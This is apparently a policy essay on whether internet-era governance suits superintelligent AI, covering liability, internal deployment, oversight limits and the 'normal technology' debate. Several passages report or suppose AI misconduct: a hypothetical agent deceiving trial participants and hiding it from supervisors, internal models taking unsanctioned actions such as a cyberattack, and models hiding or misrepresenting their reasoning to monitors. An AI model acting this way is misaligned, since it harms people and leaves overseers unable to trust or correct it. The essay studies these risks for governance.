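Vermeer concludes that the internet model suits AI only if the risks are minimal. For AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment, he takes nuclear governance as the model. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and runs on ordinary computers, he prefers institutions like those that grew up around genetic engineering, and warns against repeating the encryption controls. On this reasoning, the internet's success is a poor argument for governing superintelligence the same way, because the internet began without any obvious danger to human life.

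Vermeer's comparison has weaknesses. He chose these technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to copy their governance for AI, and four cases cannot show which feature made the difference. He also counts a bad outcome as a governance failure only if it results from a breach of existing controls, so harm from a legal product does not count, however serious. This definition makes the internet look more successful, since most complaints about social media concern things the law allowed.

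### The cost of waiting on social media

Social media's effects on its users are hard to measure because heavy users may differ from everyone else to begin with. Facebook's early expansion offers a way around this problem. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004, then admitted other colleges in stages until it opened to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates of Facebook's arrival at 775 American colleges with 17 consecutive rounds of a national survey of student health.

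Braghieri and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one college gets Facebook in 2004 and another a year later. If mental health worsens more at the first college than at the second during that year, the extra worsening is the estimated effect. Lasting differences between colleges cancel out, and so do national events that affect all students alike. The estimate is only valid if the colleges would have followed similar trends without Facebook. As a check, the researchers also compared students at the same college, in the same round of the survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

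After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect that an earlier review found for losing a job. On a standard depression questionnaire, this corresponds to 27 in 100 students having depression instead of 25. The effects were largest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics already put them at higher risk, and they grew with longer exposure. More students reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

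Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was unfavourable comparison with other people. The effects were stronger for students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. The researchers calculate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

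The paper lists several limits. The students reported their own symptoms, the results may not apply to other age groups, and the early site lacked many later features. Users may also learn to protect themselves over time. A full assessment would have to weigh the harm to mental health against benefits such as easier contact with distant friends and family.

Another problem for the argument about timing is that the study measures harm from a product, while delay caused only the part of that harm that an earlier law would have prevented. It is hard to name a law that would have done much in 2004. Facebook then had no "like" button, and it had no news feed until September 2006, so many of the design changes in Meta's 2026 settlement would not have applied. The senators may be right that later inaction did harm, but this study cannot show how much.

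The internet's record shows how slowly evidence can arrive. Braghieri and colleagues published their study of Facebook and mental health in 2022, 18 years after Facebook's launch and in the year the EU adopted its Digital Services Act. The survey answers they used date from the years around Facebook's expansion, so a health agency with the same data could have looked for an effect more than a decade earlier. Once everyone could join, researchers lost their natural comparison group, the people who did not yet have access. Regulators could have required companies to release products in stages and share data with researchers without first having to predict the harm.

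### The cost of a heavy law

The GDPR is the usual example of regulation that went too far. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. Until the law approached, about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when it took effect. Over about a year, 1.4 million apps left, some 1.1 million more than usual. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

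The apps that left in the three quarters around the law's arrival were mostly obscure, with an average combined market share of 3.3%. Janßen and colleagues worried more about the apps that never appeared. Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so higher costs deter good ideas as well as weak ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall.

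The researchers then used an economic model to simulate removing 47.2% of the apps available in 2017. They estimated the effect on consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay. In the long run, it fell by about 32% if an app's success was completely unpredictable, and by 17.5% if developers could predict it slightly. The larger loss comes to about $29 per user a year. Using earlier studies of what privacy is worth to app users, they valued the reduction in intrusive requests for data at between $1.13 and $11.25.

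The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. Of the apps from EU developers, 42.1% disappeared in the year after the GDPR took effect. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues attribute the similar rates to the law's worldwide reach, but the same pattern would appear if something other than the GDPR had removed apps everywhere.

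Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think Google, rather than the GDPR, caused the fall in the number of Play Store apps. In the version of their critique published by the University of Oxford (2022), they point out that the store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Google had announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and was removing outdated apps, copies and apps without a privacy policy. Apple's store, which has always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop. Europe also produced less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law drove out a third of all apps.

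This seriously weakens the claim about departures, though Kollnig and Binns infer the timing of Google's purge partly from the fall in numbers that they want to explain. Only Google has the records that could separate the two causes. Google's actions alone are less likely to explain the fall in new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry roughly halved at Apple as well. But Apple had its own reason to admit fewer apps, since it tightened its rules in 2017 against those built from commercial templates.

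Janßen and colleagues gathered more direct evidence in October 2019 by surveying 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey may understate these losses because it reached only developers who were still in business. The law did eliminate some apps, but the claim that it eliminated a third of the world's apps remains unproven.

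The GDPR's benefits are uncertain too. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in the presence of third-party tracking, in which outside companies collect data about users' behaviour. A few large firms still controlled most of this tracking. Janßen and colleagues found that new apps became somewhat less intrusive. The share that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, but part of that decline had begun before the law. They were reluctant to judge the GDPR on their results alone.

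The GDPR is better evidence of the burden a law imposes than of when to pass one. Millions of apps already existed when it took effect, and their developers had to choose between paying for compliance and withdrawing them. An earlier law would have had fewer products to disrupt, but it might also have discouraged new ones before anyone knew which would be valuable. Neither of the two empirical studies compares an early rule with a late one, so they do not show when a legislator should act.

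### When there is no second attempt

Most of the mistakes in this history left time to correct them. Administrators cleaned up after the Morris worm within days. Developers can still launch an app that the GDPR delayed, and Meta can redesign Instagram after a settlement. Some people suffered permanent losses, since stolen personal files cannot be made secret again and students cannot get back lost years. But the institutions that had to learn from these harms survived them and could pass better laws afterward.

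Mueller's advice to respond to problems as they arise assumes that people will still be able to respond. The advice is reasonable for computer worms and bad apps, and may well be right for much of AI, but it doesn't help with a failure that leaves nobody able to respond. A long record of recoveries is also weak evidence that such a failure is unlikely, because people can only write the history of technologies they survived.

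Nuclear weapons are the closest thing to a relevant precedent, and governments began to control them without waiting for a nuclear war between two armed powers. Bommasani and colleagues observe that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and the governments of the 1950s had also seen two cities destroyed. Forecasts about superintelligence have no comparable theory behind them. The internet's history is a good reason to collect evidence early and to act faster on harms already visible, but a case for licences or international inspection has to rest on the properties of superintelligence itself.

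## What about superintelligence could defeat the rules used for the internet?

Internet governance has depended on five assumptions: people survive accidents and learn from them, a human is responsible for each harmful act, technology changes slowly enough for legislators to follow, danger begins when a company releases a product, and officials can understand what they regulate. There are five main arguments for governing superintelligence differently, each against one of these assumptions. Some apply to the AI agents already in use, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, while others apply only to an AI far beyond human abilities.

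### Harm that nobody can repair

Liability and patching both depend on learning from a loss. If a superintelligence caused a disaster too large for any company to pay for or any institution to repair, neither would protect against it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts much of this, although he wants liability to be the main tool for governing AI. After a catastrophe, he writes, either damages would bankrupt the company or the legal system would no longer work, so a developer who knows this has too little reason to be careful.

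Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses instead. In his example, an AI running a trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. If the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

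American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they distrust awards that are many times the ordinary damages. The ratio here is 200 to 1. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that suitable near misses might be hard to find, and that such awards would give companies a very noisy signal about what to change.

Weil would also make developers buy insurance in proportion to their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer who could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk could not deploy the model, so the requirement would partly work before any harm occurs. But insurers, too, can cover only limited losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes they could cover all or most of a loss of roughly $20 billion, which is 2% of the catastrophe in Weil's example, and treats existential risks as commercially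 uninsurable. Governments can pay for larger disasters than insurers can, but they could not pay for human extinction.

The answer depends mainly on whether small failures would come before large ones. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that his method doesn't work for risks unlikely to produce warning shots. An AI that hid its aims until it could achieve them would give no warning. He sees no strong reason to expect this, and in most branches of engineering small failures do come first.

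Even if liability fails, licences might not do better. Regulators know how to make a nuclear power station safe, but Weil points out that nobody knows how to do this for an arbitrarily capable AI. He thinks no rules short of a global ban on AI above some level of capability would ensure safety. A licensing agency would also have to judge a system before seeing it fail, so it would have less information than a jury has after a failure.

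### Acts without a responsible user

Internet law generally holds people responsible for what they post, sell or break into, and their liability often depends on what they knew or intended, as it does under the American law on bomb-making instructions. An AI agent pursuing a goal can choose a harmful means that nobody requested or foresaw. Rules that require a guilty user would then leave nobody to punish for some serious harms.

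*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a founder who uses AI agents instead of staff. One agent collects market data, another designs a prototype and a third prepares forecasts for investors, all without supervision. The agents could break a website's terms of service, infringe a patent or mislead the investors without the founder telling them to. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons.

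Several lawyers think existing doctrine can handle such cases. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, recommend judging conduct by objective standards of reasonableness rather than by anyone's intentions. Courts have never been able to observe intentions directly, and Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, note that judges routinely infer intentions or impute them to someone. Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI's conduct to identifiable human principals. *Acting with AI* (2026) borrows from the law on people who do harm together, under which courts already consider who controlled, authorised or could have foreseen the act.

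Giving the AI itself legal personhood could make matters worse. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns that the manufacturer of a self-driving car could then tell victims to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. At present, the law treats a trading program as an extension of its user, so the user is bound by the program's mistakes. Chesterman would keep that principle and add traceable code, strict duties of oversight and proof that somebody can pay damages.

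These replies deal well with the question of who pays, which legislators could settle for today's agents with an ordinary statute. It is harder to say how the law would influence the agent itself. Kolt notes that officials could penalise an agent by banning it from some activities, confiscating its assets, altering it or destroying it. But developers may not want to build in penalties that lose them business, people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and the threat may not deter an agent whose motives differ from a person's or a company's. Chesterman makes a similar point about licensing, liability and sanctions. They all depend on the state's power to compel obedience, and a true superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to restrain it.

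Developers could instead build agents that obey the law without needing a threat, as *Law-Following AI* proposes for high-stakes uses such as government. But obeying the letter of the law would not always be enough. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI the world's financial data and laws and telling it to maximize profit legally. Schneier expected it to find loopholes, including some that people would never notice. Kolt would prefer agents that treat the law as a duty and respect its purpose, but regards it as an open question whether anyone can build them.

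### Progress faster than legislation

The EU and Britain took almost two decades to adopt general duties for social media. If AI systems take over AI research, their capabilities could change greatly within one parliamentary term. Legislators who wait to study a system before writing rules for it would then be regulating an obsolete one.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist has "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (Pachocki, 2026). Scheduled inspections could also fall behind. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects new tools to it every day in February. By March the system may have quite different abilities, although no single change was large enough to require a report.

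AI has not yet taken over the work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. According to Fortune (2026), people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. These reports describe one moment, but the argument is about where the trend leads.

The companies' motives are also a reason to treat their warnings with some caution, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can help to sell it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* observed that both companies published warnings about AI outpacing regulation in the same fortnight that they released their strongest models and filed to go public. But Pachocki also asks for compulsory safety standards that could cost OpenAI a great deal. Developers would have to meet them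 before continuing, and outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them.

His proposal suggests the strongest objection, that speed is partly a choice. A list of required safeguards may be out of date within months, but a rule that forbids further training until a system passes a safety test can last much longer. If developers have to stop until then, faster research doesn't help them get ahead of the law. The difficulty is that somebody must be able to tell whether a system has passed.

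### Danger before release

Product and platform law mostly applies when a company sells something or opens it to the public. AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. If a model can do serious harm while it is only used internally, laws that take effect at release will come too late to prevent it.

A company's internal use of an AI system can be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper explain that employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to comply with any request. A company may let such a system read its private code, change experimental software, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Customers, journalists and outside researchers often discover faults in public products, but they don't see this internal use.

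In August 2026, staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2", mainly for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An internal model can also affect people outside the company developing it. Fortune (2026) reported that models in internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

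More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. In tests, they said, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

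Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their descriptions of the tests. Some of the sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Mills, the internal models do not yet outperform people in virtually every field, so the danger that worries these employees does not depend on superintelligence.

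Some of the insiders want to keep future frontier models inside the companies. That would reduce misuse by the public, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would also put the most capable systems where the law is weakest.

The best reply is that laws can apply before release. Companies that work with dangerous pathogens, new chemicals or pesticides follow safety rules long before they sell anything. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, propose these industries as models for AI. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover use inside a company. Regulating AI at the research stage would be a big change for software, but nuclear operators already have government inspectors on site, and drug companies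 submit their plans before human trials.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and send officials a confidential summary every quarter. Kwon and Casper found several weaknesses. Neither state law defines how much use counts as "extensive", a term that helps decide when a company must review its assessments. Officials receive summaries rather than test data and cannot independently check them. In the EU, companies must submit the most detailed reports only when they place a model on the market.

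An agency also often has to know that a system exists before it can demand information about it. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. A legislature could require them to register the models too. This problem is therefore a good reason to extend familiar rules to development, but a weaker reason to invent a new kind of law.

### Decisions that overseers cannot judge

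Audits, court review and regulatory approval all depend on people who can tell a good decision from a bad one. A superintelligence might reach its decisions through reasoning that no human could follow. If so, auditors could still write reports and judges could still hold hearings, but they would have no real control over those decisions.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) develops this idea by examining an arrangement in which people give a superintelligence limited public authority, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Rost begins by noting that political theorists assume, but seldom state, that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds, so that citizens can follow the reasons for a decision, judge their rulers' record and recognise abuse. Rost calls this cognitive comparability.

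Next, Rost collects six conditions from political theory and AI safety research and treats each as necessary for acceptable authority. Rost first applies each condition to a human institution, or to software that people use, to see what makes it work in practice, and then considers the superintelligence.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing case | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
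| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | COMPAS, a program that informs criminal sentences | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what it does, demand explanations and impose penalties | Central banks | Fails at present, but technical progress could help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
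| Non-domination | It has no uncontrolled power to interfere in people's lives | European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions could help |
| Resilience | Society can carry on if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions could help |

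Central banks are an example of how people can control experts. Legislators, with help from economists, can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. A weakness in one check does not remove the others, so legislators can still question and replace the leaders of a secretive bank.

The hypothetical AI has limited authority under a constitution, people can override or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. Four conditions still fail because of the gap in capability, no matter how people design the details.

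Legitimacy fails because citizens cannot assess the AI's reasons. Rost separates two causes, opacity and incomprehensibility. COMPAS is opaque because its developer keeps its workings secret, and better access or tools can fix opacity. Incomprehensibility is worse because people could see every step of the reasoning and still not understand it. Non-domination fails even if the AI treats people well, since their freedom would depend on it continuing to do so. Subsidiarity fails because legislatures would keep handing more work to a system that does everything better. Resilience fails because so much would depend on one system, although several AIs checking one another might reduce that danger.

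Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI independently, so all three checks fail together if the overseers lose that ability. Rost, however, considers accountability and corrigibility mainly technical problems.

A regulator who examines a superintelligence needs the same ability, even if the AI holds no public office. Rost also applies the distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility to the regulation of language models. OpenAI mainly checks whether safety training carries over to new situations by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. So far the problem is opacity, which research might still reduce.

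AI also helps write rules, including those for its own behaviour. Kolt notes that five Anthropic employees and "several Claude models" were among those who wrote the "constitution" that guides Claude. If AI judges or legislators ever reasoned in ways people could not understand, citizens might not know what the law required of them.

One criticism of Rost's analysis is that it is circular, because conditions that require understanding will exclude anything people cannot understand. Rost replies that the test is not rigged, because the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. This is only a partial answer, because it shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but the hypothetical AI fails on legitimacy largely because of how Rost defined it.

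A stronger objection is that people often judge results without following the reasoning. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found, and patients can see whether a treatment works. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, which they can judge from its record. Rost calls this the most promising route, but warns that a superintelligence could influence the measurements people use to judge it. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. That would probably work better for repairing a power grid than for setting foreign policy over fifty years.

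### Intelligence and power

Most of these arguments also apply to AI short of superintelligence. Today's agents can act in ways their users never intended, and companies already use powerful models internally. A system could cause an irreversible catastrophe even if it were dangerous in only one respect, such as being able to help terrorists build a biological weapon. Recursive self-improvement requires AI that can do most AI research, which could arrive before AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Only two claims depend on superintelligence: that no state could enforce the law against such a system, and that no human could understand its decisions.

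Kapoor and Narayanan reject both claims in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the concept of "superintelligence" conflates intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Few heads of government are the most intelligent people in their countries. People became powerful through tools and institutions rather than bigger brains, and they can use AI as another tool. A brilliant program with no money, network access or authority could do very little, so a society can protect itself by controlling what AI systems are allowed to do.

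The usual answer is that intelligence helps to acquire power. Heads of government employ scientists and generals because they need their expertise. Pachocki argues that an AI could be dangerous without exceeding every human ability, because "it just needs to surpass enough of them". He expects agents to be able to get into all but the most secure computer systems, and some to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. An AI without a body can also hire people to do things in the physical world, and Kolt mentions websites where AI agents can already do this.

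Companies give AI systems power, so the systems may not need to seize it. A system that can change code and start training runs is more useful than one that only answers questions, and a cautious developer may lose business to a less cautious one. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that being smarter does not make a system unstoppable. But this is reassuring only if companies and governments restrict what AI can access, and keep those restrictions working as the systems get better at breaking into computers.

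| Argument | Internet-era tool disabled | Assumption needed | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repair the harm | Lawsuits for damages, and patches after an attack | A catastrophe could come without smaller failures first; superintelligence not required | Near misses are likely, and courts could punish them heavily |
| No user is responsible | Rules that depend on a person's knowledge or intent | Agents choose harmful means that nobody requested; only the claim that no state could restrain them needs superintelligence | Courts can hold developers and users to objective standards |
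| Progress outruns legislation | Laws written after studying a product, and scheduled reviews | AI can do most AI research | A rule that stops training until a system passes a test does not depend on keeping pace |
| Danger arises before release | Product and platform duties that begin at release | Internal models can cause serious harm; already relevant to current systems | Laws on pathogens, chemicals and reactors already apply before anything is sold |
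| Overseers cannot judge decisions | Audits, court review and regulatory approval | The reasoning is beyond human understanding, which needs true superintelligence; hidden reasoning is already a problem | People can judge results and limit AI to areas where they can check them |

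## Why do some researchers think familiar governance is enough?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, and in Asterisk they wrote that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work. But they think a new capability has to pass through several slow stages before it changes society, and that people can intervene during those stages.

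### From invention to daily use

Narayanan's slide presentation of the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with software. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an AI code editor. In early adoption, some individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Diffusion is the wider spread of such uses, which may require firms, social norms and laws to change.

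Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage can only move so fast. Inventors need expensive hardware, and they tend to crowd around popular ideas, which is why the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades. Product developers have to learn from real-world use, where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a car that drives badly can kill someone. Learning about people can be slower still, since testing a medicine or an economic policy means experimenting on them.

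Adoption is slow where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example in criminal justice. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

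Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow diffusion is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Large gains came only when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. They expect AI to take decades to spread for similar reasons, even if research becomes much faster.

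Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improving AI would not change this. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, they say, and many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their argument is partly a recommendation, because they wrote that these limits "are (and should be)" external. A company could remove these limits by giving its AI unrestricted access to money and computers.

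The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption. Many doctors started using ChatGPT in clinical decisions without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. The group also doubts that learning has to be slow, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months and future AI may need as little practice. Neither example is conclusive. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision, and a teenager has years of experience of the physical world before the first driving lesson. But the examples suggest that the long delays of the past came from particular technologies and cautious buyers, and may not apply to every use of AI.

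The reply is more persuasive about AI companies. They face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and can use a new model almost as soon as they have trained it. The claim that risk begins with deployment therefore holds only if "deployment" includes a company's internal use.

Slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers, because a hospital must train staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on an AI, while a thief needs only access to a model. Workers and employers may therefore have decades to adapt, but slow adoption doesn't give hospitals and banks that long to prepare for an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor effectively concede this. They want society to prepare for sudden increases in offensive capabilities, such as help for bioterrorists, and for the sudden spread of a capability after a theft or an open-weight release. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

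### Small tasks before large ones

In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor think no organisation would let such a system gain that much power. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system important powers only after it has performed reliably in less important tasks.

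Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, did better than its more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes, and that the threat of losing a licence helped to restrain the companies. In this example, familiar governance already includes licensing, the kind of advance rule that supporters of special treatment want for frontier models.

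Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where it is very hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm and competition pushed companies away from safety. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The journalist Derek Thompson summarizes their view as saying that a period of "safety chaos" is normal before regulations catch up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining. Such a period is tolerable only if the early accidents are small enough for society to recover from.

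A deceptive system is a harder case because it would behave well in tests and early uses, then do harm once it had enough power. Success in lesser tasks would therefore prove little. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on further defences if detection fails. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the value of examining a model depends on how developers design it and how much they invest in tools for interpreting it.

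By November 2025 their position was more cautious. In Asterisk, they and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned (acting against people's intentions), often in ways that evaluations miss. Both groups advised treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and not giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

This advice is safer than relying on a good record, but it weakens the original argument. If evaluations can miss misalignment, a company should withhold dangerous powers even from a system that has never made a serious mistake, though its competitors may grant them sooner. *AI 2027* also expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential for the strongest systems.

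Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls that come mostly from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program can reach only the data and tools it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Stock markets introduced new ones after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Designers can also make important actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because that would either cancel most of the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve actions without checking them.

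### Risks that may turn out to be zero

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, so the 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and further observations settled the question. But when an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the number mostly reflects uncertainty about future events and decisions, which more observation is unlikely to settle.

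Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and research could find out whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category but not nuclear war. For speculative risks, they recommend gathering evidence and avoiding drastic restrictions. They also distrust numerical estimates of AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither similar past events to count, as car insurers do, nor a precise model for calculating the odds, as poker players do. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

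The asteroid example partly supports the AI Futures Project, which objects to putting off preparation for speculative risks. While the estimate was 2%, it would have been sensible to keep measuring and also think about how to deflect the asteroid or evacuate people. Watching an asteroid also doesn't make it more dangerous, whereas finding out whether people can control a much more capable AI may require building one.

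The risk from AI also depends on what developers decide to train and what access companies give their systems, so it has more in common with the risk of nuclear war than with a fixed fact like an orbit. Research might narrow the range of estimates without showing that the risk is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is a good reason to fund that research, but governments still have to choose a policy before they have the results.

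### Defences outside the model

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think these refusals will always be unreliable, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away a password. An attacker might use AI to scan the social media profiles of a company's employees, find those who have posted personal information, write each of them a convincing email, and use the stolen passwords to get into accounts. Only the attacker's own software connects these steps, so the model has no way to distinguish the attacker's request for a persuasive email from an advertiser's.

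Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks reach their victims. Mail services can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious websites, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and employers can train their staff. These defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the email, and they don't stop honest businesses from using AI to write. They would similarly concentrate defences against biological weapons on screening and on the purchase of dangerous materials and equipment. They oppose giving models a lot of personal information to help them judge a user's intentions, because attackers could steal it.

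The phishing example is more convincing for writing an email, which looks innocent, than for breaking into accounts with stolen passwords, which a model could refuse to help with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals can deter casual attackers. They have good reason to say that refusals cannot be the main defence, especially for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

Much then depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it often will, as bug-finding tools called fuzzers did. An article in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that attackers in cyberspace mainly have to deceive, defenders mainly have to detect, and AI models are excellent at detection but poor at deception. Defenders may lose that advantage if models become better at deceiving people, as OpenAI's chief scientist expects they will.

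In *A Mythos moment?*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. They agree that frontier AI strengthens both attackers and defenders, but warn that asymmetric costs may favour attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

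Slow diffusion is also a problem for defenders. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. But if hospitals take many years to adopt AI for treating patients, they may also be slow to adopt it for protecting their networks. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to give defenders incentives to use AI, which implies that defences will not always spread fast enough without help.

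### Four groups of resilience policies

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies they favour into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting democracy, a free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity for defence and good policy | Research on risks, transparency from developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation, public understanding of AI | Still useful |
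| Protections that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to use AI, incident reports, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and authority more widely | Competition, open-weight models, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

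Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that only the fourth group could make a superintelligence harder to control. They hoped that people with very different forecasts could agree on the other three, and to some extent this has happened. In Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team joined them in supporting transparency rules, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. A government can adopt these measures without deciding which side is right.

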